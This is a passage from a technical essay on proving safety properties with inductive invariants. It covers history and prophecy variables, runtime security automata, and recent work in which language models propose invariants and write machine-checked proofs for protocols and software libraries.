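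The Σ₂ᵖ result does apply to methods that use the system's description, because it assumes that the algorithm is given the full description. If theorists are right that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ have no fast algorithm, no method can quickly find a short invariant for every system that has one. But a description that someone wrote for a purpose often contains clues about why the system works, which a worst-case theorem does not account for.

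Padon and colleagues report that the systems researchers they dealt with were willing to change a program if a tool explained clearly why no invariant existed in its language. They consider such an explanation more useful to a programmer than a warning that the program may be unsafe.

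## Recording the past when safety depends on the path taken

Every invariant so far has been a condition on the system's current state, but many rules depend on how the system reached that state. A limit on total spending depends on all earlier payments, and "never send a message after reading a private file" depends on the order of two events. If the state contains no information about those events, no condition on it can express the rule, and someone has to add a variable that records them.

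### Payments with a limit on the total

Suppose a system can make any number of payments, but each must be between 1 and 30, and the total must never exceed 100. A reviewer who checks only the size of each payment will approve four payments of 30, which add up to 120.

If the state contains only the latest payment p, no condition on the state can express this breach. After three payments of 30, p is 30 and the total is within the limit. After a fourth, p is still 30 but the total is over the limit. Any condition on p is therefore true in both cases or false in both. "p is at most 30" is inductive, but it implies nothing about the total.

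We can add a variable t for the total, which starts at 0 and goes up by p with each payment. The limit is now t ≤ 100. It fails the step check because a payment of 30 takes t from 90 to 120. The system can reach 90 in three payments, so the property is false and we can't prove it by strengthening it. Recording the total lets us detect the breach but doesn't prevent it.

To prevent it, someone has to change the payment rule so that the system pays p only if t + p ≤ 100. Then t ≤ 100 passes the step check by itself, because the rule limits the new total. But t is now part of the system, so someone has to build it, keep it accurate, and make sure the system checks it before every payment.

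An *auxiliary variable* is added only for the proof and never influences the real variables. If it records something about the past, it is a *history variable*. The total t was a history variable until the payment rule depended on it, when it became a real variable that the system had to store. *Auxiliary Variables*, a page in Learn TLA+, an online guide to Lamport's specification language, gives the same rule of thumb that a history variable should be made real if the system's behaviour depends on it.

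A total that the system never reads can still be useful in a proof. Suppose the system starts with three vouchers and uses one for each payment, which must still be at most 30. The number of vouchers left, v, doesn't show how much the system has spent, so we still need the total, t, to state the limit. On its own, t ≤ 100 fails the step check on an unreachable state where t is 90 and v is 1. The invariant t + 30v ≤ 90 passes, because a payment raises t by at most 30 and lowers 30v by exactly 30. Since v is never negative, t is at most 90. Here t is auxiliary, because the vouchers limit spending and the system works the same way without t.

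### A value that may occur only once

In *Proving Prefix Safety Properties*, a thread on the TLA+ forum, Schultz (2020) asked about an even smaller system. A counter x starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and stops at 2. The property is that x equals 1 at most once. It is a safety property because a run violates it at a definite moment, when x becomes 1 for the second time. But the value of x at that moment doesn't show whether x has become 1 for the first time or the second.

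Schultz added a variable that holds a list. The list starts empty, and each step appends the new value of x. The property is now a condition on a single state, namely that no two entries in the list are 1.

This property is true but fails the step check. If x is 0 and the list already contains a 1, the property holds, but the next step makes x equal to 1 and appends a second 1. The counter can't reach the first state, because its list is always empty when x is 0. The property still allows that state because it doesn't connect the list to x.

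The invariant that connects x to the list is that x is 0, 1 or 2 and the list equals 1, …, x (empty when x is 0). The invariant holds at the start. If it holds before a step, the step appends x + 1 to the list and raises x by 1, so it holds afterwards too. Every number in such a list occurs once, which proves the property.

The counter has no access to the list and still never repeats a 1, so Schultz was puzzled that a proof should need the list.

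Stephan Merz replied that recording the past is the standard way to prove such properties, but offered an alternative. He wrote a small *monitor*, a second system with one on-off variable that turns on when x becomes 1 and stays on. While it is on, the monitor forbids any step to 1. To prove the property, we show that the monitor allows every step of the counter. This usually requires a history variable too, but here the current value of x shows whether x has already been 1, so the condition "x ≥ 1" can replace the monitor's variable. The condition is false at the start, becomes true when x becomes 1, and then stays true. Once x is at least 1, the next value is at least 2, so no step breaks the monitor's rule.

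To avoid the list, Schultz also suggested treating the moment when x becomes 1 as a new start and proving that x is never 1 after it. Lamport showed in the same thread that this works for any property of the form "once P is true, Q is true from then on". It takes two ordinary invariance proofs. The first shows that some condition holds in all reachable states. The second starts from any state that satisfies both this condition and P, and shows that Q holds from there. Lamport thought that writing properties directly in temporal logic is practical only for simple cases. As an example of the difficulty, the first formula Schultz posted was wrong, and he had to correct it the next day.

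### Adding a record without changing the system

A proof about a system with an added, or auxiliary, variable is useful only if it also applies to the system without that variable. Susan Owicki and David Gries gave rules for this in 1976, as part of their method for proving properties of processes that run at the same time. Hannemann and Bredereke state the rules precisely in their 2004 lecture notes, *The Proof Method of Owicki & Gries*. An auxiliary variable may appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables, never in a test that decides whether a step can happen or in the calculation of a real variable's new value. Deleting it therefore changes neither which steps happen nor what they do to the real variables.

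The auxiliary assignment must also always have a result, as E. R. McCurley pointed out in 1989. Hannemann and Bredereke give an example in which a program sets y to 0 and, in the same step, sets an auxiliary variable to 1/0. Division by zero has no result, so the program never finishes, and the statement "if the program finishes, y is 2" counts as true. If we delete the auxiliary variable, the program finishes with y equal to 0, and the statement is false.

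Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give the corresponding rule for systems described by an initial condition and a step relation. To add a history variable h:

- Add one equation to the initial condition that sets h to some expression in the real variables.
- Add one equation to each kind of step that sets h′, the new value of h. The expression may use the real variables' values before and after the step, and the old value of h.
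- Change nothing else.

They state as a theorem that the system with h hidden then allows exactly the same runs as the original. Deleting h from any run leaves a run of the original, because the additions only restrict the system. Conversely, we can add h to any run of the original by calculating it one step at a time. The equations always supply a value, so h never blocks a step. The rule concerns only the form of the definitions, so anyone can check it by reading them, without understanding why the system works.

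An easy mistake when adding a record is to restrict the system as well. Suppose someone models the original payment system, which never consults t, and writes the payment step as "t′ = t + p and t′ ≤ 100". The first half only records the total, but the second removes the fourth payment of 30 from the model. The proof now succeeds, while the actual system still pays out 120. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988 report; 1991 journal paper) rules this out by requiring that, whatever the record contains, the system can still take every step it could take without the record.

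The rules don't guarantee that the record is accurate. If card payments add p to t and bank transfers leave t unchanged, both equations have the permitted form. The real system's behaviour is unaffected, and any proof about t is valid, but t isn't the total because it omits bank transfers. Someone still has to compare the equation for each kind of step with what the variable is supposed to record.

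### Why some proofs need auxiliary variables

A proof method is *complete* if it can prove every true statement of the kind it deals with. Owicki and Gries's method is incomplete without auxiliary variables, as an example with only two processes and one number shows.

Suppose y starts at 0 and two processes each add 1 to it once, in a single step. When both have finished, y is 2. The method attaches a condition to each process before its step and another after it, and the result must follow from the two final conditions. Suppose these conditions can mention only y. If process 1 goes first, y is 1 just after its step, so its final condition must be true when y is 1. The same holds for process 2 if it goes first. Both final conditions are therefore true when y is 1, so together they can't imply that y is 2.

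Hannemann and Bredereke add two auxiliary variables, z₁ and z₂. Both start at 0, and each process sets its own to 1 in the same step that adds 1 to y. In a slightly shortened form, the conditions are:

| | Before its step | After its step |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | z₁ = 0 and y = z₂ | z₁ = 1 and y = 1 + z₂ |
| Process 2 | z₂ = 0 and y = z₁ | z₂ = 1 and y = 1 + z₁ |

If a process's first condition holds before its step, its second condition holds afterward. The step also preserves both of the other process's conditions, because it raises y and the process's own z by 1 together. At the end z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so y is 2. The z variables don't affect y or the order of events, so y also ends at 2 in the program without them.

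These variables record very little about the past, only whether each process has taken its step yet, which its current position in the program already shows. Lamport's version of the method avoids them by letting conditions mention that position directly, and he describes Owicki and Gries's variables as partly a workaround for not being able to do this. If the state includes everything that affects what the system can do next, and the property concerns single states, then auxiliary variables are never necessary in principle, because the set of reachable states is already an inductive invariant.

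A record of the past is necessary when the property concerns the past. Recording the whole past is always enough for a safety property. Any violation happens within a finite beginning of the run, so a complete record contains it as soon as it happens. "The record so far contains no violation" is then a condition on one state. If this condition always holds, the reachable states of the system with its record form an inductive invariant that proves the property. As before, this guarantees that an invariant exists, but not that anyone can write it down.

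A record of the past may also be needed to compare two descriptions of a system. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes two programs that read numbers and, after each one, output the average so far. One stores the sum and the count, while the other stores the full list. To show that the list program does what the sum program specifies, we calculate the sum and count from the list in every state. Such a translation from the states of one description to the states of another is called a *refinement mapping*. There is no refinement mapping in the opposite direction, because the list can't be recovered from the sum and count. For example, the inputs 3 and −2 give a sum of 1 and a count of 2, as do 0 and 1. Adding a history variable that lists the inputs to the sum program makes the mapping possible.

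### Variables that predict the future

Sometimes the missing information is about the future. Abadi and Lamport's example is a specification (a formal statement of what a system is supposed to do) that chooses ten values and then displays them one by one. A program chooses each value just before displaying it. Nobody watching the display could tell the difference. But a refinement mapping would have to translate the program's first state into a state of the specification that already contains all ten values, and a record of the past can't supply them because the program hasn't chosen them yet.

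Abadi and Lamport introduced *prophecy variables* for this purpose. A prophecy variable holds a guess about what the system will do, and the model allows only steps that agree with the guess. This obeys the rule against restricting the system because the model includes a run for every possible guess. Each run of the original system therefore corresponds to a run of the enlarged one in which every guess is correct. A run with a wrong guess may get stuck, but that can't violate a safety property.

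They also proved a completeness theorem. If a program implements a specification, then adding history and prophecy variables to the program is enough to make a refinement mapping possible. The theorem has three technical assumptions:

- The program's requirements about what must eventually happen don't add any safety requirements of their own.
- Any finite beginning of what an observer can see is compatible with only finitely many hidden histories of the specification.
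- If the specification forbids a complete run, its visible part and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show that.

When the specification states only safety properties, it can always take a form for which a refinement mapping exists.

The theorem has been more useful as reassurance than as a method. Lamport and Merz say in their 2020 paper that they could never use the original prophecy variables on a realistic example. Their replacement makes narrower predictions, such as which of several possible steps will happen next. For instance, if a program can either process an input or discard it, the variable predicts "do" or "undo". They also prove a completeness theorem for a simpler kind of prediction, but warn that the proof encodes entire runs into states. They describe this as putting "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof", and say it would give a model checker impossibly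 complex states.

A record of the past is enough to show that a bad thing never happens. Prophecy variables, which predict the program's future choices, matter when a specification makes hidden choices earlier than the program does.

### Turning a rule about the past into a test of the present

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism must decide whether to allow each step before the program takes it, so it needs a record of the relevant part of the past. Schneider's *security automaton* keeps this record in its current state. Each state determines which steps the program may take and which state the automaton moves to after each one. If the program's next step is not allowed, the mechanism stops the program.

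His first example is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Two states are enough:

| Automaton's state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Stop the program | Stay |

A single on-off variable r, which records whether a file has been read, can hold the automaton's state. The rule concerns the order of events in the whole run, but enforcing it only requires checking that r is off before each message.

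An inductive invariant shows why the test is enough. The proof adds a complete list of the program's actions so far. The invariant is that no message in the list comes after a file read and that, if r is off, the list contains no file read. The program sends a message only when r is off, so the list contains no earlier read. Reading a file turns r on and puts the read at the end of the list, so no message follows it. Other actions don't affect the invariant. Only the proof needs the list, so the running system has to store only r.

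The payment limit works the same way, with the total t as the automaton's state. The automaton allows a payment of p if t + p ≤ 100, and then moves from t to t + p. The limit of 30 on each payment can be a separate automaton with a single state. Schneider recommends building large policies out of small ones like these, and stopping the program if any of them would stop it.

He gives three requirements for this to work. The program must not be able to change the automaton's state, or it could turn r off. The automaton must also recognise every relevant action. There may be many ways to send a message, some obvious and others deep inside the system, and the rule fails if its definition of "send" leaves one out. Finally, the mechanism must be able to stop whatever would break the rule. It can't enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing even if it stops the program.

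Some rules can't be checked from a record of the past, however complete. For example, a rule against leaking information may forbid a public value from depending on a secret one. Checking this requires knowing what the public value would have been if the secret had been different, which the record of one run doesn't contain. In practice, a mechanism enforces a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, which also blocks harmless messages.

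If someone can prove that the program never sends a message after reading a file, this property doesn't need to be enforced, and r can go back to being auxiliary. Otherwise, r has to be stored at run time so that the property can be enforced.

### Lamport's objection

Lamport thinks people should avoid history variables when they can. A program's next step depends on its current state and not on its history, so a proof based on a history variable "doesn't capture the real reason why a program works". In his experience, proofs without them teach more about the algorithm. In the extreme case, someone records the entire run in a history variable, argues about the order of events exactly as she would have informally, and presents the result as an invariant.

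Schultz had the same worry about his own work. He suspected that history variables had led him to reason about sequences of events, and that he had sometimes not properly understood what in the current state kept more complicated protocols safe.

The objection is about understanding, since a proof that follows the rules for adding variables is correct even if it explains little. Understanding matters in practice because someone who changes the system needs to know which part of the state the proof depends on. The counter never returns to 1 because it never goes down. The proof that uses "x ≥ 1" shows this almost directly. In the proof that uses the list, this fact is implicit in the claim that the list equals 1, …, x.

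Lamport makes an exception for correctness conditions that are themselves about history. The limit on total payments is one, since it can't be stated without the total unless the state already determines it. His objection is still a good guide to choosing the invariant, because even when a history variable is needed to state the property, the proof that it holds has to rely on the real state. In the voucher system, someone might also record the number of payments and try to prove that it never exceeds three. This is true, but it fails the step check because nothing in the condition rules out a fourth payment. The proof works only when a clause connects the recorded number to the vouchers, which actually prevent the system from paying again.

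### How much to record

A record is too small if it looks the same after two pasts that the rule treats differently. The counter shows this with three possible records:

| What the variable records | Property as a condition on one state | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether x has ever been 1 | Impossible, since the value is the same after one visit to 1 and after two | None |
| The number of times n that x has been 1 | n ≤ 1 | n is 0 when x is 0, and 1 when x is 1 or 2 |
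| Every new value of x | No two entries are 1 | The list is 1, …, x |

(Merz's monitor manages with a single on-off variable because it forbids a step, not a state.)

A record that the system has to consult is sufficient if any two pasts with the same record should allow the same future steps. Under a spending limit of 100, three payments of 30 and nine payments of 10 both leave 10 to spend, so recording the total is enough. But totals of 60 and 80 need different records, since a further payment of 30 is acceptable only after 60. If both had the same record, the system would have to either refuse that payment after 60 or allow it after 80.

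The system can keep a smaller record if people accept a stricter rule. Counting payments and stopping after three keeps the total within the limit, but also forbids ten payments of 10. But a small change to the rule can require a larger record. If the limit of 100 applies to any period of 30 days, the total so far is no longer enough, and the system has to keep the date and amount of each payment until it is 30 days old.

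Some facts are lost unless the model records them at the right moment. Learn TLA+ describes a client that queries a database, which may change before the answer arrives. We can state that the answer was correct when the client asked only if the model saves the database's value at that moment.

A complete record of the past holds enough information for any safety property, but it is awkward to work with. The payment invariant would have to refer to the sum of a list of any length, and the step check would need facts about how appending a number changes a sum. The record also grows at every step. A switch that turns on and off forever has two states, but adding a log of every change gives it infinitely many, so a model checker that could examine the switch alone instantly would never finish. Schneider notes that some safety properties need unlimited memory, for example that a variable always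 equals the sum of all its earlier values. But he observes that real security policies need only modest amounts, and he saw no reason to expect specialised ones to be different.

So it makes sense to start with the smallest record that can express the property, and to examine any counterexample to induction before enlarging the record. If the counterexample starts from a record that doesn't match the rest of the state, such as x = 0 with a record that x has already been 1, the invariant needs a clause that connects the two. A longer record would only allow more mismatches. If the two do match, but could also have come from a different past after which the step would be safe, no clause can distinguish the two pasts and the record has to grow.

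## Language models as proposers of invariants

The hardest part of strengthening a property is thinking of the right clause. Houdini can only choose from a list it is given, and IC3 can't express "an even number of switches are on" as one condition. A language model can read a protocol's description, including the variable names and comments, and suggest a clause in any form without needing a list to choose from. Many of its suggestions are wrong, but this matters less than in most uses of language models because another program checks each one.

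### Guess and check

In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement *guess-and-check*. The model proposes a candidate I, and a solver tests the three conditions of the induction rule. If all three hold, I is an inductive invariant and the system is safe, regardless of how the model came up with I. If one fails, the model gets feedback, such as a counterexample, and tries again. A wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

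ICE also separates guessing from checking, but its learner sees only examples. A language model reads the system's description as well.

The guarantee covers only what was checked. A model checker usually tests a small instance, and a clause can be true there but false in general. For example, any two groups of two servers have a member in common when there are three servers, but they may not when there are four. To cover every size, someone has to write a general proof and a proof checker has to accept it. Language models now write many of these proofs too, and the checker rejects any proof with a gap.

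### Loops in short programs

Most studies of language models and invariants use *loop invariants*, the conditions that each pass through a loop preserves, such as x = r + y × q in Hoare's division program. The programs are short, and a solver can usually test a candidate invariant quickly.

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, drew 210 problems at random from 429 that were known to have an invariant. They tried three models from 2024. The smallest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, mostly described the problem in English instead of writing a formula, so they dropped it. For the other two, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's answers passed the solver's checks:

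| | Mistral-large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 answers, no instructions | 13% | 19% |
| 50 answers, no instructions | 21% | 40% |
| 10 answers, with instructions | 21% | 27% |
| 50 answers, with instructions | 31% | 49% |

The instructions explained what an invariant has to do and how to look for one. Examples of solved problems helped more, raising the best score to 76%. Using both raised it to 78%.

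Akhond and colleagues also asked for a separate candidate for each of the three conditions. GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time on the initial condition, 40% on the final condition and only 15% on the step check. These scores are low, since a formula that is always true passes both the initial condition and the step check, and the desired result passes the final condition. The model seems to have looked for a real invariant each time, and its attempts usually failed the step check.

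The model was much worse at repairing invariants than at generating them. When a candidate failed, the researchers told the model either which condition had failed or the exact values that made it fail, and asked for a correction. At most 16% of the repairs worked. One likely reason is that a counterexample to induction doesn't show whether to exclude its first state or include its second, which is the ambiguity ICE was designed to handle.

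Li and colleagues show how repairing a candidate invariant can make it worse. In their example, a variable a starts at 0, and a loop runs m times, adding 1 to a or subtracting 1 from it on each pass. The counter j starts at 1 and goes up by 1 after each pass, and the loop ends when j is greater than m. The property to prove is that a is between −m and m when the loop ends. GPT-4o proposed the right central clause, that a is always between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but omitted the clause that j never exceeds m + 1. If m is 3, the program ends with j = 4, but GPT-4o's candidate also allows it to end with j = 10 and a = 9.

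The candidate needed one more clause. The model was told only that its clauses were correct but insufficient, and it replaced the central clause with "a is between −m and m" instead of adding one. This new clause is the property itself, and it fails the step check. With m = 3, it allows a = 3 when j is 1, and the next pass can take a to 4.

To give better feedback, Li and colleagues ask the model to write out why its candidate should work. A language model then translates the main steps of this argument into logical formulas, and a solver tests each one. Here the model had written that j equals m + 1 when the loop ends. The solver found that this doesn't follow from j > m. Given this result, the model added the missing clause and kept the others unchanged.

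Their tool, LORIS, used this method with GPT-4.1 to solve 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of another 50 that involve multiplication of variables or other non-linear properties. We can't compare these scores directly with Akhond and colleagues', because the models and problems differ. But the example suggests that the low repair rate was partly due to uninformative feedback.

### 44 attempts at two-phase commit

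An invariant is harder to find for a protocol than for a single loop because many kinds of step have to preserve every clause. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 to find such invariants. Its first example is a version of two-phase commit.

In this version, each node votes yes or no, and any node may crash at any time and never recover. The coordinator sends a commit signal if all the nodes voted yes, and an abort signal if one voted no or crashed. A flag turns on when a node votes no or crashes. The safety property has three parts:

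- No node commits while another aborts.
- If a node has committed, all nodes voted yes.
- If a node has aborted, the flag is on.

The property is true but fails the step check. It allows a state where an abort signal has been sent to one node even though the flag is off. That node can then abort, which violates the third part.

Cao and colleagues first asked the language model for the complete invariant. A model checker tested each answer, and the language model tried again after receiving the counterexample. It ran out of time after 44 attempts without finding an invariant. Its answers had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but it kept adding clauses that were too strong, such as "if the coordinator has sent an abort signal, some node has not voted yes".

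That clause is wrong, though it sounds right because the coordinator never aborts when every node votes yes and stays up. If a node votes yes and then crashes, the coordinator sends an abort signal although every node has voted yes, so the clause excludes a reachable state. As with strengthening by hand, adding clauses can't repair such a candidate. The counterexamples didn't identify the faulty clause, and the model went back and forth between similar answers.

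### The same model inside an IC3 loop

Cao and colleagues' tool, IC3Syn, keeps IC3's frames but gets its clauses from the language model. A control program manages the frames and never asks for a whole invariant. Instead it repeats these steps:

1. A solver-based model checker looks for a state in the last frame that leads to a violation in one step, and traces predecessors back through earlier frames, as IC3 does.
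2. When the trail stops at a state with no predecessor in the frame before, the control program looks for a clause it already has that excludes this state. If none is suitable, it asks the model for 10 to 15 new ones. The prompt contains the protocol, the bad states, and the earlier clauses that passed or failed.
3. A second model checker tests the new clauses on the reachable states of a small instance and discards any that are false in one of them.
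4. The control program adds a remaining clause to the frame only if it is true initially and steps from the previous frame preserve it.

In the first bad state for two-phase commit, an abort signal had gone to only one node. The model suggested 15 clauses, and the control program chose "the abort signal has gone to no node or to every node". The corresponding clause for commit signals already excluded the next bad state, so the program didn't need to call the model. Five of the search's seven rounds reused earlier clauses in this way, so it called the model only twice. The search took 171 seconds and produced 11 clauses, which the tool then reduced to 8.

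The third step catches the mistake that made the model fail when it worked alone. A clause that excludes a reachable state now fails separately, before it can invalidate the whole invariant, and the next prompt includes the state where it failed. This test requires exploring whole runs, so it is practical only because the instance is small.

If the model never supplies a usable clause, the tool's control program still makes progress by excluding the bad states it has collected, as in the crudest version of the strengthening loop. The search therefore always ends eventually on a finite instance.

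### Results on 29 protocols

Cao and colleagues tested IC3Syn on 29 protocols and compared it with four older tools. Endive builds clauses from a pool of conditions that a person supplies. IC3PO extends IC3 to take advantage of the many interchangeable computers in a protocol. SWISS tries every candidate that fits a template, and DistAI generates candidate clauses from simulated runs and weakens them until they pass. Each tool had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the two hardest.

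| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS | 17 of 29 |
| DistAI | 13 of 29 |

On these problems, adding the IC3 loop helped more than using a stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker of the two language models, solved more protocols with the loop than Claude Opus 4.6 did alone, including both versions of two-phase commit in the collection, which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to solve.

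The advantage over the older tools is narrower. All four solved the two-phase commit example in 30 seconds or less, and IC3PO took only two seconds. Only three of the 29 protocols went unsolved by every older tool that attempted them: a network switch that learns where to send data, a variant of Paxos, and a protocol from the database company MongoDB. But the older tools are less general. Endive needs an expert to choose its conditions, and the other three accept only protocols written in restricted logics.

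The model alone solved 23 protocols, 20 of them in under 25 seconds each, and was faster than IC3Syn on 19 of the 23. So someone choosing between these two methods could ask the model for the whole invariant first and start the IC3 loop only if that fails. The failures are hard to predict, though. One of the six was a simple lock protocol that IC3PO solved in three seconds and IC3Syn solved with an invariant of three clauses.

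The MongoDB protocol was the hardest. It is a version of Raft in which the set of servers can change while the system is running, and it is different from the version that Dardik and Kang split into components. The property to prove is that each term has at most one leader. IC3Syn took about 75 minutes and found 15 clauses besides the property. Eight of them concern a single server and came early in the search. Four relate pairs of servers, and the last three concern *quorums*, groups large enough to make a decision. One of these requires that, for any two servers s and t, every quorum of s's configuration contains a server that either has reached t's term or has a newer configuration than s. This prevents an out-of-date group from acting as if nothing had changed. The model had to infer this clause from individual bad states, each showing only a few servers.

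Cao and colleagues removed clauses one at a time, repeating the check each time, and found that 8 of the 15 were redundant. They mention an archived result in which Endive solved this protocol, but they could not reproduce it, even with 38 hand-made conditions. They think the archived result depended on conditions that already contained much of an expert's knowledge.

IC3Syn's own checks cover only small instances, so the researchers also used TLAPS, a proof checker for TLA+, to prove all 29 invariants for systems of any size. Language-model agents did most of this work with little human help. The MongoDB proof has over 3,000 lines, none written by a person.

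People have published invariants for many of these protocols, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. That can't fully explain the results, because the same model failed six times when it worked alone. Still, a new protocol would be a better test than another version of Paxos.

Claude Opus 4.6 is also no longer the latest model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny of Anthropic gave its successor, Opus 5.5, a few short prompts to formalise a piece of the company's software. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including errors in the timing of events. The 44 failed attempts were made with a model from early 2026 and may not be typical of newer ones. Cao and colleagues' remark that finding inductive invariants is beyond current agents may not hold for newer models either. They cite *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and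 colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

By autumn 2026, language models were proving properties of ordinary compiled software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

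The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to the library. The test checks only the inputs it runs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

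OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software converted the existing tests into formal specifications and Claude then wrote proofs for Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Woos and colleagues' proof of Raft was a major project in its time and had about 50,000 lines.

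A proof that covers every input up to 64 MB can't check each pass of a loop separately, because a loop that reads the input may run tens of millions of times. The proof needs an invariant, or an equivalent induction, for each such loop. Suppose a loop reads a buffer of n bytes, using i for its position. The invariant's main clause is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. Together with the test i < n at the start of each pass, this clause guarantees that the program never reads beyond the buffer. In machine code, the invariant must also specify which register holds i, where the buffer is in memory, and which other parts of memory the loop leaves unchanged. Most of these clauses follow directly from the code. Like the regular invariants that Kondo generates, they take a lot of work to write but little insight.

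Trying to prove a false property can expose a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found, and prepared fixes for, hundreds of errors that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs cover only the chosen entry points, so a program that calls the same library in another way may still crash it. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and to a model of the Linux environment, but most desktop computers and phones use other processors. Not crashing is also a modest requirement, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet it. In one case, Claude proved something stronger, that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

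### AlphaProof Code and Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project with a more ambitious specification. A team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the software behind the Signal messaging app. One agent writes the specification with human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if the checker for the Lean proof language confirms that it establishes the approved specification.

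The properties concern how two people agree on keys and keep changing them. One, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Both depend on when the theft happened, so stating them requires some record of past events.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that the proofs don't justify, namely the specification and the description of what each machine instruction does. The proofs are about 250 times as long, but only the checker has to process them.

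This result is also narrower than the headline suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not everything in libsignal. But they do apply to the compiled code, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

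Experts remain closely involved in some such projects. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that the companies Zellic and V12 combined language models with expert guidance to produce a proof about a complete Linux program for the x86 processors common in desktop computers.

### Where finding the invariant is still the bottleneck

Finding invariants no longer seems to be the main obstacle to proving that ordinary sequential code won't crash. Each loop mostly needs facts about its own variables and memory, many loops resemble one another, and a wrong guess affects only a small part of the proof. The 123 libraries show that a model can supply many such facts, but we can't infer from a count of finished proofs how often the method would fail on other software.

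Tools can also find invariants for most small protocols described in a few dozen lines. IC3Syn solved its Paxos variant in about 30 minutes, whereas the invariant for IronFleet's Paxos took experts months to find and prove. The comparison favors the tool, because the experts also had to connect their protocol to running code and had fewer published invariants to learn from, but the improvement is still large.

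The invariant remains hard to find when a clause has to connect distant parts of a system. The MongoDB protocol needed such clauses, and so does a Linux parser the verification company Runtime Verification has been working on. The parser goes through its input twice, first counting the items and then writing them to memory. If the count is too low, the second pass writes beyond the available space, which caused a known security bug. The company has proved that the count is never too low. The full theorem still requires an invariant that relates the parser's position in the input to the structure of the data, and the company has reduced this to four smaller statements it has not yet proved. Reading one loop isn't enough to find that invariant, because it depends on how the whole input is organised.

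Slow checks are another problem. Guess-and-check works well when wrong guesses can be rejected quickly, but on the MongoDB protocol a single step check could take more than 400 seconds, and the checks used much of the 75 minutes. A better model would make fewer wrong guesses, but it wouldn't make each check faster. Cao and colleagues also let agents run the tools themselves, but the agents stopped too early and lost time on repeated calls, so a fixed procedure worked better.

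Tolmach and Klaus, who also work at Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their argument fits the two large projects well. Existing tests supplied the specification for the libraries, which made it possible to cover so many, and people had to guide and approve the specification for Signal. The argument fits the MongoDB protocol less well, because its specification was a single sentence about leaders and the effort went into the invariant's clauses.

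All of these systems had a precise model before the search began. Without one, a language model can still suggest a plausible clause, such as the one about abort signals and yes votes, but no solver can find the reachable state that refutes it.

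## What a reviewer still has to judge

The proofs about the 123 open-source libraries run to 180 million lines, which is too many for anyone to read. Nobody needs to, because a proof checker has checked every line. The theorems would still be true if the invariants in those proofs were ugly, repetitive or baffling.

### What a trusted check removes

We can confirm an inductive invariant without understanding it. Once a trusted program has confirmed the three conditions of the induction rule, it doesn't matter who proposed the invariant or why. The redundant clauses in IC3Syn's invariant for the MongoDB protocol would annoy a human reader, but the proof is still valid with them.

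Someone still has to trust the checking program. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq limit how much code must be trusted by checking every proof, however long, with the same small core program.

The checker takes the model and the safety property as given, so people have to judge whether the model describes the real system and whether the property is the one they want. Tolmach and Klaus warn that if a language model writes the model, the property and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, either can be wrong without anyone noticing. They point out that experts worked for years on the specification of the seL4 kernel, which is about 8,700 lines of C, before any proof mattered.

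### Three valid proofs that are worth nothing

The robot on the grid starts at (0, 5) and moves north or south-east. The invariant x + y ≥ 5 proves that it always stays more than 3 away from the origin. Small changes to the model or the property can make the proof worthless even if it is still valid.

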